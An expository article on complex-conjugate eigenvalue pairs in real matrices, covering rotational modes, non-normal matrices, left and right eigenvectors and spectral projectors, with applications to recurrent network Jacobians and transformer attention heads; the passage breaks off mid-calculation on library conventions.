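# Complex eigenvalue pairs and rotational modes in learned linear maps

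## What does a complex-conjugate eigenvalue pair do in a real matrix?

A linear map takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns another vector whose entries are weighted sums of the first vector's entries. A matrix holds the weights. Large neural networks contain hundreds or thousands of matrices whose entries are learned in training, and one way to study what such a matrix does to vectors is to compute its eigenvalues. Many of these are usually complex. In a real matrix, a complex eigenvalue always comes with its complex conjugate, and the pair describes a rotational mode, which is the part of the map that turns vectors by a fixed angle and rescales them by a fixed factor in a plane within the larger space.

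An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a non-zero vector v that A only rescales:

A v = λ v

The number λ is the eigenvalue. The equation is equivalent to (A − λI) v = 0, where I is the identity matrix, and it has a non-zero solution v only if the determinant of A − λI is zero. For an n × n matrix, that determinant is a polynomial of degree n in λ, so there are n eigenvalues, counting repeats. If the matrix is real, the polynomial has real coefficients, but its roots may be complex. For example, λ² + 4 = 0 has the roots 2i and −2i.

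The online textbook chapter *Complex Eigenvalues* shows why the non-real eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs. Because A is real, taking the complex conjugate of both sides of A v = λ v gives A v̄ = λ̄ v̄, where the bar marks the conjugate. So if a + ib is an eigenvalue with eigenvector v, then a − ib is an eigenvalue with eigenvector v̄. Because of this pairing, a real matrix with an odd number of rows must have at least one real eigenvalue.

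Complex eigenvalues appear when a real matrix rotates vectors. For example, rotating the plane by 40 degrees moves every nonzero real vector off its original line, so none of them can satisfy A v = λ v, although some complex vectors do.

### The plane that turns

Split the complex eigenvector into its real and imaginary parts, v = u + iw, and write λ = α + iβ. *Circle Math*, a set of notes on rotations and eigenvalues, multiplies this out:

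A u + i A w = (αu − βw) + i (βu + αw)

Since A, u and w are all real, the real parts on the two sides must agree, and so must the imaginary parts:

A u = αu − βw
A w = βu + αw

Both right-hand sides are combinations of u and w. The matrix therefore maps every vector in the plane of u and w to another vector in the same plane, which makes it an invariant plane. (It really is a plane. If u and w lay on one line, v would be a complex multiple of a single real vector a, and then A a = λ a would have a real left side and a non-real right side. The control-theory paper *Exact Output Steering with Vanishing Controls in Weighted Shift Dynamics* (2026) uses this argument.)

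The turning shows once λ is in polar form, λ = m e^(iθ). The modulus m = √(α² + β²) is the distance of λ from zero in the complex plane, and θ is its angle from the positive real axis, so that α = m cos θ and β = m sin θ. Take any vector xu + yw in the invariant plane and keep track of its coordinates x and y. One application of A gives

(x, y) → m (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ)

which is a rotation by θ, from w towards u, together with a rescaling by m. After k applications the angle is kθ and the factor m^k, because A^k v = λ^k v. A full turn takes 2π/θ steps, or 360/θ with the angle in degrees. The eigenvalue 0.78 + 0.45i, for instance, has modulus 0.9 and angle 30 degrees. Its period is 12 steps, and by the end of one turn a vector in the plane has shrunk to about 0.28 of its starting size. With m above 1 the vector would spiral outwards, and with m equal to 1 it would go round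 forever.

The formula *Circle Math* gives for the angle, θ = arctan(β/α), works only when α is positive. The eigenvalue −√3 + i lies at 150 degrees, but the arctangent of its ratio is −30 degrees, and the textbook warns against computing it blindly for this reason. The two-argument arctangent in most programming languages avoids the error. Either partner in the pair gives the same motion, because taking a − ib changes the sign of both w and θ. The usual choice is the partner with positive imaginary part, so θ lies between 0 and 180 degrees. A turn of 206 degrees one way is the same map as a turn of 154 degrees the other way.

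The vectors u and w are not unique. Any nonzero complex multiple of v is also an eigenvector, and multiplying v by e^(iφ) mixes its real and imaginary parts. Two programs can therefore return quite different u and w for the same mode, so it is better to compare the planes that u and w span.

In the coordinates x and y, the matrix acts as a 2 by 2 block. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) points out that applying this block is the same arithmetic as multiplying by a complex number. Network designers also use the equivalence in the other direction. *Mamba-3* (2026) describes a language-model architecture that updates a state at every word, and proves that its complex-valued update equals a real one made of 2 by 2 rotation blocks.

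If the matrix has a full set of independent eigenvectors, the space splits into such planes, one for each conjugate pair, and lines, one for each real eigenvalue. Any vector is then a sum of components in these planes and lines, and each component evolves independently. In three dimensions, a complex pair leaves one real eigenvector direction. For an ordinary rotation, this direction is the axis, which is perpendicular to the plane, but in general it need not be.

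### Seven weekdays

Let a vector have seven entries, one for each day of the week, and let Monday be the vector with a 1 in the first entry and zeros elsewhere. The cyclic shift matrix moves each entry to the next place and the last entry to the first, so it maps Monday to Tuesday and Sunday to Monday. Seven shifts return every vector to itself, so every eigenvalue satisfies λ⁷ = 1. The eigenvalues are the seven seventh roots of unity, evenly spaced around the unit circle. Bamieh (2018) derives this for a cycle of any length in *Discovering Transforms*, along with the eigenvectors, whose entries are successive powers of a root of unity.

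| Eigenvalues | Turn per day | Period | Order of the days round the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | no plane: all seven days coincide |
| 0.62 ± 0.78i | 51.4° | 7 days | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| −0.22 ± 0.97i | 102.9° | 3.5 days | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| −0.90 ± 0.43i | 154.3° | 2.33 days | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The eigenvector for the real eigenvalue has seven equal entries, so the shift leaves it unchanged. In the plane of the slowest-rotating pair, the days lie in calendar order around a circle, and each shift rotates them by a seventh of a turn. The days also lie on circles in the other two planes, where each shift rotates them by two-sevenths and three-sevenths of a turn, respectively.

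All of the modes are necessary to get from one day to the next. The Monday vector contains an equal amount of each, and after one shift the entry in Monday's own place is

(1 + 2 cos 51.4° + 2 cos 102.9° + 2 cos 154.3°) / 7 = (1 + 1.25 − 0.45 − 1.80) / 7 = 0

as it should be. An operation that looks like a plain lookup ("after Monday comes Tuesday") is thus also a sum of three rotations and a constant.

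Language models represent weekdays in something like the slowest of these planes. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, over template sentences for each day. The averages lie in calendar order around a circle, with neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart; even spacing would be 51.4 degrees. This arrangement does not establish that the model works out "three days after Friday" by rotating the circle by three steps.

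*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculation in the same model and found that it instead does ordinary base-10 addition, then converts the sum into a day. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 does the addition for days, months, hours and plain sums. Transplanting the relevant part of the internal state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, the 14th month counting from January. The circle for the answer becomes reliably detectable at the last word of the prompt only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined the inputs. A circle among the vectors is therefore poor evidence that any matrix in the network rotates it.

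### Elliptical orbits

The weekday shift never changes the length of a vector. Most matrices with complex eigenvalues are less tidy, and a very small one is enough to show the difference. Let A have the rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), so that it sends (x, y) to (−4y, x). Its eigenvalues solve λ² + 4 = 0 and are ±2i: modulus 2, angle 90 degrees, period four steps. One might expect every vector to double at each step. Starting from (1, 0), the orbit is

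(1, 0) → (0, 1) → (−4, 0) → (0, −4) → (16, 0)

and the length grows by a factor of 1, then 4, then 1, then 4. Over four steps that makes 16, which is 2⁴, so the modulus gives the right average (the geometric mean of 1 and 4). It is not the gain of any single step in this orbit. The angle is an average in the same way. The vector (1, 1) goes to (−4, 1), a turn of 121 degrees, and then to (−4, −4), a turn of 59.

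The unevenness comes from the eigenvector, which for λ = 2i is (2i, 1), giving u = (0, 1) and w = (2, 0). In the coordinates x and y of the previous derivation, the motion is a rotation with doubling. But one unit along w is twice as long as one unit along u, so a circle in those coordinates is an ellipse in the original space. Halving the matrix brings the modulus to 1, and the point (2, 0) then travels to (0, 1), (−2, 0), (0, −1) and back, around an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. The textbook describes such a matrix in general as one that "rotates around an ellipse".

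A mode can grow before it decays. Dividing A by 3 gives eigenvalues of modulus 2/3, so every vector eventually decays to zero. But (0, 1) first maps to (−1.33, 0), which is a third longer, and then to (0, −0.44). Treating the modulus as the gain per step would wrongly predict that the vector shrinks on the first step.

### Normal, non-normal and symmetric matrices

The two examples differ in whether they are normal. A real matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose, A Aᵀ = Aᵀ A, and non-normal otherwise. *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* (2020) explains that normal matrices are exactly those with a complete set of orthonormal eigenvectors, meaning eigenvectors of unit length at right angles to one another. The cyclic shift is normal because its transpose is its inverse, so both products are the identity. The 2 by 2 example is non-normal because A Aᵀ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal, while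 Aᵀ A has 1 and 16.

If the eigenvectors v and v̄ of a conjugate pair are orthogonal, then |u|² − |w|² + 2i (u · w) = 0, so u and w have equal length and are perpendicular, and the orbit at modulus 1 is a circle. Normality also requires the planes of different modes to be perpendicular to each other, so a matrix can have circular orbits in every plane and still be non-normal.

The same article lists the only two forms a real 2×2 normal matrix can take. It is either symmetric or has rows (a, b) and (−b, a), which makes it a rotation times a scale factor. The article also describes Peter Henrici's measure of departure from normality, which is the square root of the difference between the sum of the squared entries of A and the sum of the squared moduli of its eigenvalues. This measure is √(17 − 8) = 3 for the example and zero for any normal matrix.

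The largest possible gain in a single step is the norm of the matrix, which is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue modulus and equals it for normal matrices. For non-normal matrices, the norm of A^k is at most κ times the k-th power of the largest modulus, where κ, the condition number of the eigenvectors, measures how far they are from being orthonormal. κ has no upper limit in general, but in the example it is 2, so the gain over k steps is at most twice the k-th power of the largest modulus.

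A has the same eigenvalues, ±2i, as the plain doubling rotation whose rows are (0, −2) and (2, 0). The two matrices also have the same square, so they give identical results after any even number of steps and differ only after an odd number. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, make the general point for networks that a normal and a non-normal matrix with identical eigenvalues carry an input forward equivalently in the long term but may treat it very differently in the short term. Only the short-term behavior matters in a network that applies a matrix once or a few times. Non-normality also means that the left eigenvectors, which determine how strongly an input excites each mode, point in different directions from the eigenvectors above.

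Symmetric matrices, those equal to their own transpose, are normal and have only real eigenvalues, so they cannot rotate in this sense. A 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has complex eigenvalues exactly when (a − d)² + 4bc is negative. In a symmetric matrix b equals c, which makes this expression a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. In any dimension, a symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions and stretches, shrinks or flips vectors along each. This can change where a vector points: the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal sends (1, 1) to (2, 1). But applying it repeatedly only moves the vector's direction closer to the first axis and never takes it full circle. Half-turns are an exception, since flipping both axes of a plane rotates it by 180 degrees, with −1 as a repeated real eigenvalue. Covariance matrices are symmetric, so they have no complex eigenvalues.

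Asymmetry alone does not produce rotation. The matrix with rows (3, −1) and (1, 0) is asymmetric, but the discriminant of its characteristic polynomial is 9 − 4 = 5, so both eigenvalues are real. A 2×2 matrix has complex eigenvalues only when its off-diagonal entries have opposite signs and are large enough to outweigh the difference between its diagonal entries. Most eigenvalues of large random matrices are complex, so finding complex pairs in a trained network is not very informative.

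### The matrices inside neural networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary in a vector, the hidden state h. Kerg and colleagues write its update as

h_(t+1) = φ(V h_t + U x_(t+1) + b)

Here x is the new input, b is a constant vector, and φ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each entry. The network applies V at every step, so the powers of V matter, and therefore so do the moduli and angles of its eigenvalues. But φ makes the network non-linear, so the eigenvalues of V alone do not determine how the state moves.

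The standard remedy is the Jacobian, the matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of the new state changes with the j-th entry of the old one. Shifting the old state by a small vector δ shifts the new state by about J δ. In the network above, J is V with each row multiplied by the slope of φ at that entry, so its eigenvalues usually differ from those of V. Analysts often compute J at a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, because the same J then applies at every step and a small disturbance δ becomes about J^k δ after k steps. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applies this method to networks that classify the sentiment of a text. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) uses the same approximation to express the effect of a past word on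 the present state as a power of the Jacobian, with one factor for each step since the word arrived. If that Jacobian has a complex pair, the part of the word's effect that lies in the mode's plane rotates as it fades or grows, so its direction depends on how long ago the word arrived.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, in terms that have become common. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Some layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's. Two matrices describe a head. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, takes two tokens' vectors and returns a score, and the scores determine how much one token attends to the other.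 The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes for a token it attends to.

The OV and QK matrices are both square, with the dimensions of the residual stream, so both have eigenvalues. Most of these are zero because a head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. With a stream of 4,096 dimensions and a head of 128, at least 3,968 eigenvalues are zero. The OV matrix maps one stream vector to another, so a complex pair acts as derived above: within the pair's plane, the head writes a rotated and rescaled copy of what it read. The QK matrix produces a number, which can't be fed back into the matrix, so the picture of an orbit does not directly apply.

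A whole transformer layer also has a Jacobian. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) treat depth as time and each layer as one step, h → h + f(h), and describe every conjugate pair of the step's Jacobian as a spiral in a two-dimensional subspace. Because the layer adds f(h) to the stream, its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of f, and each eigenvalue is 1 plus an eigenvalue of f's Jacobian. A pair ±0.5i in f's Jacobian, which by itself gives a quarter-turn, becomes 1 ± 0.5i in the layer's Jacobian, which gives a turn of 26.6 degrees and a stretch of 1.12. The next layer has different weights and so a different Jacobian, and a plane that is invariant under one layer need not be invariant under the next. A period of 2π/θ layers is therefore meaningful only where successive layers share the plane and the angle.

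## Why can a mode read from one plane and write to another?

The complex eigenvector of a rotational mode gives the plane in which the rotation appears. It does not settle which inputs start the rotation, or how strongly. For that one needs the left eigenvector, a non-zero vector l with

lᵀ A = λ lᵀ

The ordinary eigenvectors of A, which satisfy A r = λ r, are called right eigenvectors. A left eigenvector l satisfies lᵀ A = λ lᵀ. Transposing this equation gives Aᵀ l = λ l, so the left eigenvectors of A are the ordinary eigenvectors of Aᵀ. A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues but usually different eigenvectors.

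### Splitting a matrix into modes

Suppose A has n independent right eigenvectors. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix R, and put the eigenvalues in the same order on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. The n eigenvector equations become the single equation A R = R Λ, and because R has an inverse, A = R Λ R⁻¹. Write L for that inverse. Multiplying A = R Λ L on the left by L gives L A = Λ L, which means, row by row, that lᵀ A = λ lᵀ. The rows of the inverse are therefore left eigenvectors. Multiplying out R Λ L gives

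A = λ₁ r₁ l₁ᵀ + λ₂ r₂ l₂ᵀ + … + λₙ rₙ lₙᵀ

Each product r lᵀ is a column times a row, so it is an n by n matrix. It maps a vector x to r multiplied by the number lᵀx, so the output depends on x only through lᵀx and always lies along r. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) split the Jacobians of trained networks in this way in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Some of those networks take in their input along a left eigenvector and hold it along the matching right eigenvector.

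Since L R is the identity matrix, lⱼᵀ rₖ is 1 when j and k are the same and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call this biorthogonality. For two different eigenvalues there is also a direct proof, which works out lⱼᵀ A rₖ in two ways:

λⱼ lⱼᵀ rₖ = lⱼᵀ A rₖ = λₖ lⱼᵀ rₖ

Let lⱼ and rₖ be left and right eigenvectors of a matrix A. Then lⱼᵀArₖ equals both λⱼlⱼᵀrₖ and λₖlⱼᵀrₖ, so lⱼᵀrₖ must be zero if λⱼ and λₖ differ. The product of a state with lⱼ therefore picks up none of the other modes, whereas the dot product with rⱼ generally picks up some, because the right eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not all perpendicular.

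### A conjugate pair in real numbers

For a conjugate pair, the second term in the sum is the complex conjugate of the first. Adding them cancels the imaginary parts, so together they contribute

2 Re(λ r lᵀx)

to A x. Write r = u + iw, as before, and l = p + iq. Since lᵀr is 1 and l is orthogonal to the conjugate of r, the four real vectors satisfy p·u = ½, q·w = −½, and p·w = q·u = 0. The part of x that belongs to the mode is then

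P x = 2 Re(r lᵀx) = (2p·x) u − (2q·x) w

The matrix P = 2 Re(r lᵀ) is the spectral projector, which extracts the part of a vector that lies in the mode. Applying it a second time changes nothing, because it leaves a vector already in the mode unchanged. The coordinates 2p·x and −2q·x together rotate by the angle θ and scale by the factor m at each step.

The vectors u and w span the write plane, and p and q span the read plane. The magnitude of the complex number lᵀx sets the size of the orbit, and its angle sets where on the orbit the motion starts. An input perpendicular to both p and q does not excite the mode, even if it lies close to the write plane.

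*First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (Greenbaum, Li and Overton, 2019), like many other papers, defines the left eigenvector with the conjugate transpose, which gives the complex conjugate of the l used here. Using that vector in lᵀr by mistake gives exactly zero for a conjugate pair, by biorthogonality, so a zero there usually means mixed conventions. The mistake doesn't change the read plane, since conjugation only flips the sign of q, but it does make the projector wrong.

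### A worked example

Let A have the rows (0, −1, 10), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so that

A (x, y, z) = (−y + 10z, x, 0)

Without the 10, this would be a quarter-turn of the first two axes and nothing more. The eigenvalues are i, −i and 0, with or without the 10. For λ = i, the equation A r = i r requires the third entry of r to be zero and the first to be i times the second, which gives r = (1, −i, 0). For the left eigenvector, lᵀA has the entries (l₂, −l₁, 10l₁). Setting these equal to i times the entries of l gives l₂ = i l₁ and l₃ = −10i l₁. The choice l₁ = ½ makes lᵀr equal to 1, so

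l = (1, i, −10i) / 2

The eigenvalue 0 has the right eigenvector (0, 10, 1) and the left eigenvector (0, 0, 1).

The real and imaginary parts of r span the write plane, which contains the first two axes. The read plane contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −10). It shares the first axis with the write plane but is tilted about 84 degrees from it, so it almost contains the third axis.

Now feed in one unit along the third axis, which is perpendicular to the write plane. The orbit is

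(0, 0, 1) → (10, 0, 0) → (0, 10, 0) → (−10, 0, 0) → (0, −10, 0)

and it goes round for ever with amplitude 10. The left eigenvector predicts this: lᵀx is −5i, and twice its size is 10. A unit input along the first axis, which lies in the write plane, gives a rotation of amplitude only 1. The vector (0, 10, 1) shows the opposite case. It lies within 6 degrees of the write plane, but A sends it to zero, because its second entry contributes −10 to the first output and its third entry contributes +10.

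The read plane tilts because the 10 in the top row feeds the third axis into the plane of rotation. The bottom row is zero, so the plane doesn't feed the third axis in return. Any real matrix with a complex pair takes a similar form if we choose perpendicular axes with the first two in the write plane. The matrix then has a 2 by 2 block that produces the rotation, zeros below the block, and entries W to its right that feed the other axes into the plane. If W is zero, the read and write planes coincide. Otherwise the read plane tilts towards the axes that feed the rotation.

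### Removing a mode from a state

A natural way to delete a rotation from a state, subtracting the state's component in the plane where the rotation appears, makes the rotation larger in the example. The map sends the state (3, 4, 1) to (6, 3, 0), which has length 6.7. Projecting out the write plane first leaves (0, 0, 1), which the map sends to (10, 0, 0), with length 10. The output grows because the contributions of the original state's second and third entries partly cancelled, and the projection removed the second entry but not the third.

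The spectral projector P gives the correct component to subtract. Since P (x, y, z) = (x, y − 10z, 0), the mode's component of the state is (3, −6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 10, 1), which A sends to zero. The table also shows a third option, subtracting the component in the read plane.

| What is subtracted | State that remains | One step later | Coefficient of (0, 10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 4, 1) | (6, 3, 0) | 1 |
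| component in the write plane | (0, 0, 1) | (10, 0, 0) | 1 |
| component in the read plane | (0, 4.06, 0.41) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.41 |
| mode's share, by the spectral projector | (0, 10, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

Subtracting the read-plane component stops the rotation with the smallest possible change to the state, but it also removes more than half of the mode with eigenvalue 0. In general, projecting out the read plane removes the rotational mode but changes other modes. Projecting out the write plane leaves the other modes unchanged, but it sets the rotational mode to a wrong value. Only the spectral projector removes the rotational mode without changing the others.

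Removing the mode can also lengthen the state. The cleaned state (0, 10, 1) is twice as long as the one it replaced, and most of it lies in the write plane, where one might look for the rotation. Ipsen and Meyer (1995), in *The Angle Between Complementary Subspaces*, show that a projector's norm is 1 divided by the sine of the smallest angle between its null space (the vectors it sends to zero) and its range (the space of vectors it returns). In the example, the null space is the line through (0, 10, 1), the range is the write plane, and the angle between them is 5.7 degrees, so the norm is about 10. They also show that subtracting the projection has the same norm as the projection itself, so removing this mode can lengthen a vector about tenfold. In a non-linear network, so large a change may push the state into a region where the linear map no longer describes the network.

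A similar choice arises in concept erasure, which deletes information about an attribute from a model's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can recover it. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which remove a vector's component in one subspace and keep the part perpendicular to it. *LEACE* (2023) points out that erasure only requires the projection's null space to contain the directions in which the vectors covary with the attribute. The range is free, and the choice that disturbs the vectors least is in general an oblique projection, whose range and null space are not perpendicular. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses this freedom to protect a second attribute by making the range include the directions that covary with it. The spectral projector's range and null space also need not be perpendicular, but both come from the matrix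 instead of from data.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still uses orthogonal projection, to preserve the distances between vectors. That is sensible when the result goes to a new classifier, but the example shows that orthogonal projection can fail completely when the same matrix will act on the state again.

### Removing a mode from a matrix

Subtracting a mode's term, 2 Re(λ r lᵀ), deletes it from the matrix itself. Both members of the pair must be removed together to keep the matrix real. The other eigenvalues and their eigenvectors don't change. Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes from linearised networks by setting eigenvalues to zero one at a time, smallest first, to see how many modes a task needed.

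For an illustration, give the example's third mode an eigenvalue of 0.5 in place of 0 and keep all the eigenvectors. The matrix becomes

(0, −1, 10), (1, 0, 5), (0, 0, 0.5)

and subtracting the rotational mode leaves the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 0.5). This still maps (0, 10, 1) to half of itself, as it should.

Projecting the write plane out of every input instead sets the first two columns to zero and keeps the third, so an input along the third axis still lands in the write plane with a first entry of 10. Projecting the write plane out of every output removes the 10, but also the 5, which belonged to the decaying mode. All three results have the eigenvalues 0, 0 and 0.5, so the absence of the complex pair does not show that the edit removed the mode and nothing else.

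### How far apart are the planes?

Two planes in a high-dimensional space have two angles between them, called the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one plane and any vector in the other. The second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to those two vectors, each within its own plane. To compute the angles, take two perpendicular unit vectors in each plane and arrange the four dot products between one plane's vectors and the other's in a 2 by 2 matrix. The singular values of that matrix (its largest and smallest stretch factors) are the cosines of the two angles. In the example, the cosines are 1 and 1/√101, so the angles are 0 and 84.3 degrees.

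The eigenvalue condition number puts the mismatch between r and l into a single figure:

χ = ‖l‖ ‖r‖ / |lᵀr|

χ is never below 1. In the example, ‖r‖ is √2, ‖l‖ is √102 / 2 and lᵀr is 1, so χ is √51, or about 7.1. χ describes a single eigenvalue, whereas the κ used earlier describes the whole set of eigenvectors. Greenbaum and colleagues credit χ to Wilkinson and note that, for a real eigenvalue with real left and right eigenvectors, it is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between them.

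For a complex pair, χ² also depends on the shape of the orbit. Würfel, Crumpton and Fyodorov (2023), in *Mean left-right eigenvector self-overlap in the real Ginibre ensemble*, split χ² into two parts. If the pair's 2 by 2 block has rows (a, b) and (−c, a), the in-plane part is (b + c)² / (4bc), which equals 1 when b = c and the orbit is a circle. The other part comes from the strip W and is larger when the coupling is stronger or another eigenvalue is close by. In the 3 by 3 example, the two parts are 1 and 50.

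The earlier 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0, −4) and (1, 0) has only the first part. Two dimensions contain only one plane to read from or write to, so both angles are zero, but b is 4, c is 1, and χ is 1.25. A condition number above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the planes differ, so it is best to report the two angles as well.

χ gets its name from measuring how sensitive the eigenvalue is to errors in A. If A changes by a small matrix E, the eigenvalue moves by about lᵀE r / lᵀr, which can be as much as χ times the norm of E. *Perturbation results for eigenvalue problems*, a set of course notes, adds that χ tends to infinity as the left and right vectors become orthogonal. In the example, the formula predicts that changing the zero in the bottom left corner to 0.01 will shift the eigenvalue by 0.05, and the eigenvalue does move from i to 0.949i. The new entry sends some of the write plane's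 content back to the third axis, and the 10 amplifies it on its return. With 0.1 in that corner, all three eigenvalues are zero and the rotation disappears. A badly conditioned pair is also hard to compute reliably.

Large condition numbers are common even in untrained, random matrices. In *The distribution of overlaps between eigenvectors of Ginibre matrices*, Bourgade and Dubach (2018) proved that χ² is typically of order N for N by N matrices with independent complex Gaussian entries, though it is smaller for eigenvalues near the edge of the disc that the spectrum fills. Würfel and his co-authors derived the average χ² for real matrices with Gaussian entries. For most complex pairs, it is the same as the average for complex matrices, but it is higher for pairs very close to the real axis.

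For a random Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows, the squared condition number χ² averages about 4,096 near the centre of the disc, so a condition number of 64 would be unremarkable. A mode with that condition number reads from and writes to nearly perpendicular planes. If a trained matrix reads a mode from one plane and writes it to another, that is therefore weak evidence that training separated the two. The matrices of an attention head have low rank and are not Gaussian, so they should be compared with random matrices of the same shape and rank.

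### What depends on the choice of eigenvector

If r is multiplied by a complex number, l must be divided by the same number to keep lᵀr at 1. In the example, multiplying r by 2i changes the pair to (2i, 2, 0) and (−i, 1, −10)/4, and lᵀx for a unit input along the third axis changes from −5i to −2.5. The factors cancel in r lᵀ, so the projector, the two planes, the angles between them and χ do not change. The size of lᵀx is meaningful only once the length of r is fixed, and its phase only once the phase of r is fixed.

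The cancellation needs a matched pair. Many programs scale r and l to unit length separately, and then lᵀr is not 1 but some complex number of size 1/χ. The projector becomes

P = 2 Re(r lᵀ / lᵀr)

Without the division, the example's projector is about seven times too small. It also has an arbitrary phase, so it rotates the mode's component of a vector as well as extracting it. Sorting the left and right eigenvectors separately is worse, because it can pair the r of one mode with the l of another.

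### Normal matrices

If the columns of R are the orthonormal eigenvectors of a normal matrix, the inverse of R is its conjugate transpose, so each left eigenvector is the complex conjugate of its right eigenvector. That makes p equal to u and q equal to −w, so the read and write planes are the same. The condition number is 1, and the spectral projector is the ordinary perpendicular projection onto the plane. So for the cyclic shift of the weekdays, the plane in which a rotation appears is also the plane that drives it, and projecting out that plane removes the mode without changing the others. A matrix can also have identical read and write planes without being normal, as the 2 by 2 matrix with elliptical orbits does.

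### Reading and writing in transformers

A transformer's architecture doesn't require its matrices to be normal, and there is a particular reason to expect that an attention head's OV matrix, W_O W_V, is not. If W_O W_V r = λ r and λ is not zero, then r is in the column space of W_O, so the write plane lies in that space. Similarly, the left eigenvector l is in the row space of W_V, so the read plane lies there. Training adjusts the two matrices separately, and these spaces need not overlap much.

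*The Geometry of Learning* (2026) groups a transformer's matrices by whether they read from or write to the residual stream. The query, key and value matrices and the first matrices of each feed-forward block read from it, while W_O and the last feed-forward matrix write to it. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) uses only the weights to determine which stream directions each matrix can read or write. A direction in a matrix's null space never affects that matrix's output. The paper traces the extremely large entries in some models' streams to coordinates that blocks write to but later blocks can barely read.

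Single features can also have different read and write directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a model represents a feature and the direction along which a probe recovers it can be almost orthogonal. The two directions must nearly coincide if both vectors have length close to 1. For real vectors with l·r = 1, this is because the cosine of the angle between them is 1/(‖l‖ ‖r‖), so the angle can be near 90 degrees only if at least one vector is long.

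*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested in small language models whether a part of the stream perpendicular to a direction can still affect the reading along that direction in later layers. The direction was a fixed axis that separates true statements from false ones. In a band of layers after the separation had peaked, the experimenters replaced the output of the feed-forward blocks with either its component along the axis or its component perpendicular to it, and scored how well the axis still separated true from false further downstream. The perpendicular component affected this score. It cannot change the reading on the axis at its own layer, so later blocks must have converted it into a signal along the axis. Removing a random direction instead changed the score by at most 0.001. The later blocks are non-linear and the experiment did not test for rotation, but the third axis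 in the worked example similarly affects its write plane one step later.

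## How is a rotational mode computed, and when can its eigenvectors not be trusted?

Computing a matched pair of left and right eigenvectors takes only a few lines of code. Most mistakes come from library conventions and tend to produce plausible numbers instead of error messages.

### The procedure

1. Convert the weights to double precision, then compute the eigenvalues and right eigenvectors. Put the eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix R.
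2. From each conjugate pair, keep the eigenvalue with positive imaginary part and its eigenvector r. Libraries do not always sort their output, as MathWorks' *eig* warns, so anyone who sorts the eigenvalues must reorder the columns of R in the same way.
3. Get the matching left eigenvector l, either as the corresponding row of R⁻¹ or from a library routine.
4. Divide l by lᵀr, so that the new lᵀr is 1. Rows of R⁻¹ already have this scale.
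5. Form the spectral projector P = 2 Re(r lᵀ) and the mode's term in the matrix, 2 Re(λ r lᵀ).
6. Add up the terms of all the pairs and all the real eigenvalues, and compare the sum with A.

For the earlier 3 by 3 matrix A, with rows (0, −1, 10), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), the steps give the same eigenvectors, up to scale, and the same projector as the calculation by hand. The mode's term, 2 Re(i r lᵀ), equals the whole of A, as expected, because the only other eigenvalue is zero.

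Three further checks take little computation. P should equal its own square, commute with A, and have a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 2.

Computed eigenvectors can satisfy A R = R Λ and still be unusable. MathWorks gives the example of a matrix with rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 3), for which the program returns three eigenvectors with an error below 10⁻¹⁵. All three lie on the same line. The matrix is defective, meaning it has no full set of independent eigenvectors, so R has no usable inverse and no decomposition into modes exists. The comparison in step 6 detects this failure.

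For an attention head it is better to avoid the large OV matrix W_O W_V altogether, because the eigenvectors for its many zero eigenvalues are arbitrary within the null space. The small matrix W_V W_O has the same non-zero eigenvalues and only as many rows as the head has dimensions. If s and t are its right and left eigenvectors for λ, scaled so that tᵀs = 1, then the large matrix has

r = W_O s and lᵀ = tᵀ W_V / λ

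and lᵀr is again 1.

### The conjugation trap

Libraries define left eigenvectors differently. NumPy, Python's basic numerical package, uses the plain transpose, lᵀA = λ lᵀ, although its routine returns only right eigenvectors. SciPy, which also returns left eigenvectors, uses the conjugate transpose (written H), yᴴA = λ yᴴ, so y is the conjugate of l. Peterson (2002), in *linalg.eig*, confirmed on the SciPy mailing list that SciPy uses this definition because it follows LAPACK, the linear-algebra library it calls. Greenbaum and colleagues describe the choice as purely a convention.

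The consequences are easy to see with l = (1, i, −10i) and r = (1, −i, 0). The plain product is

lᵀr = 1 · 1 + i · (−i) + 0 = 1 + 1 = 2

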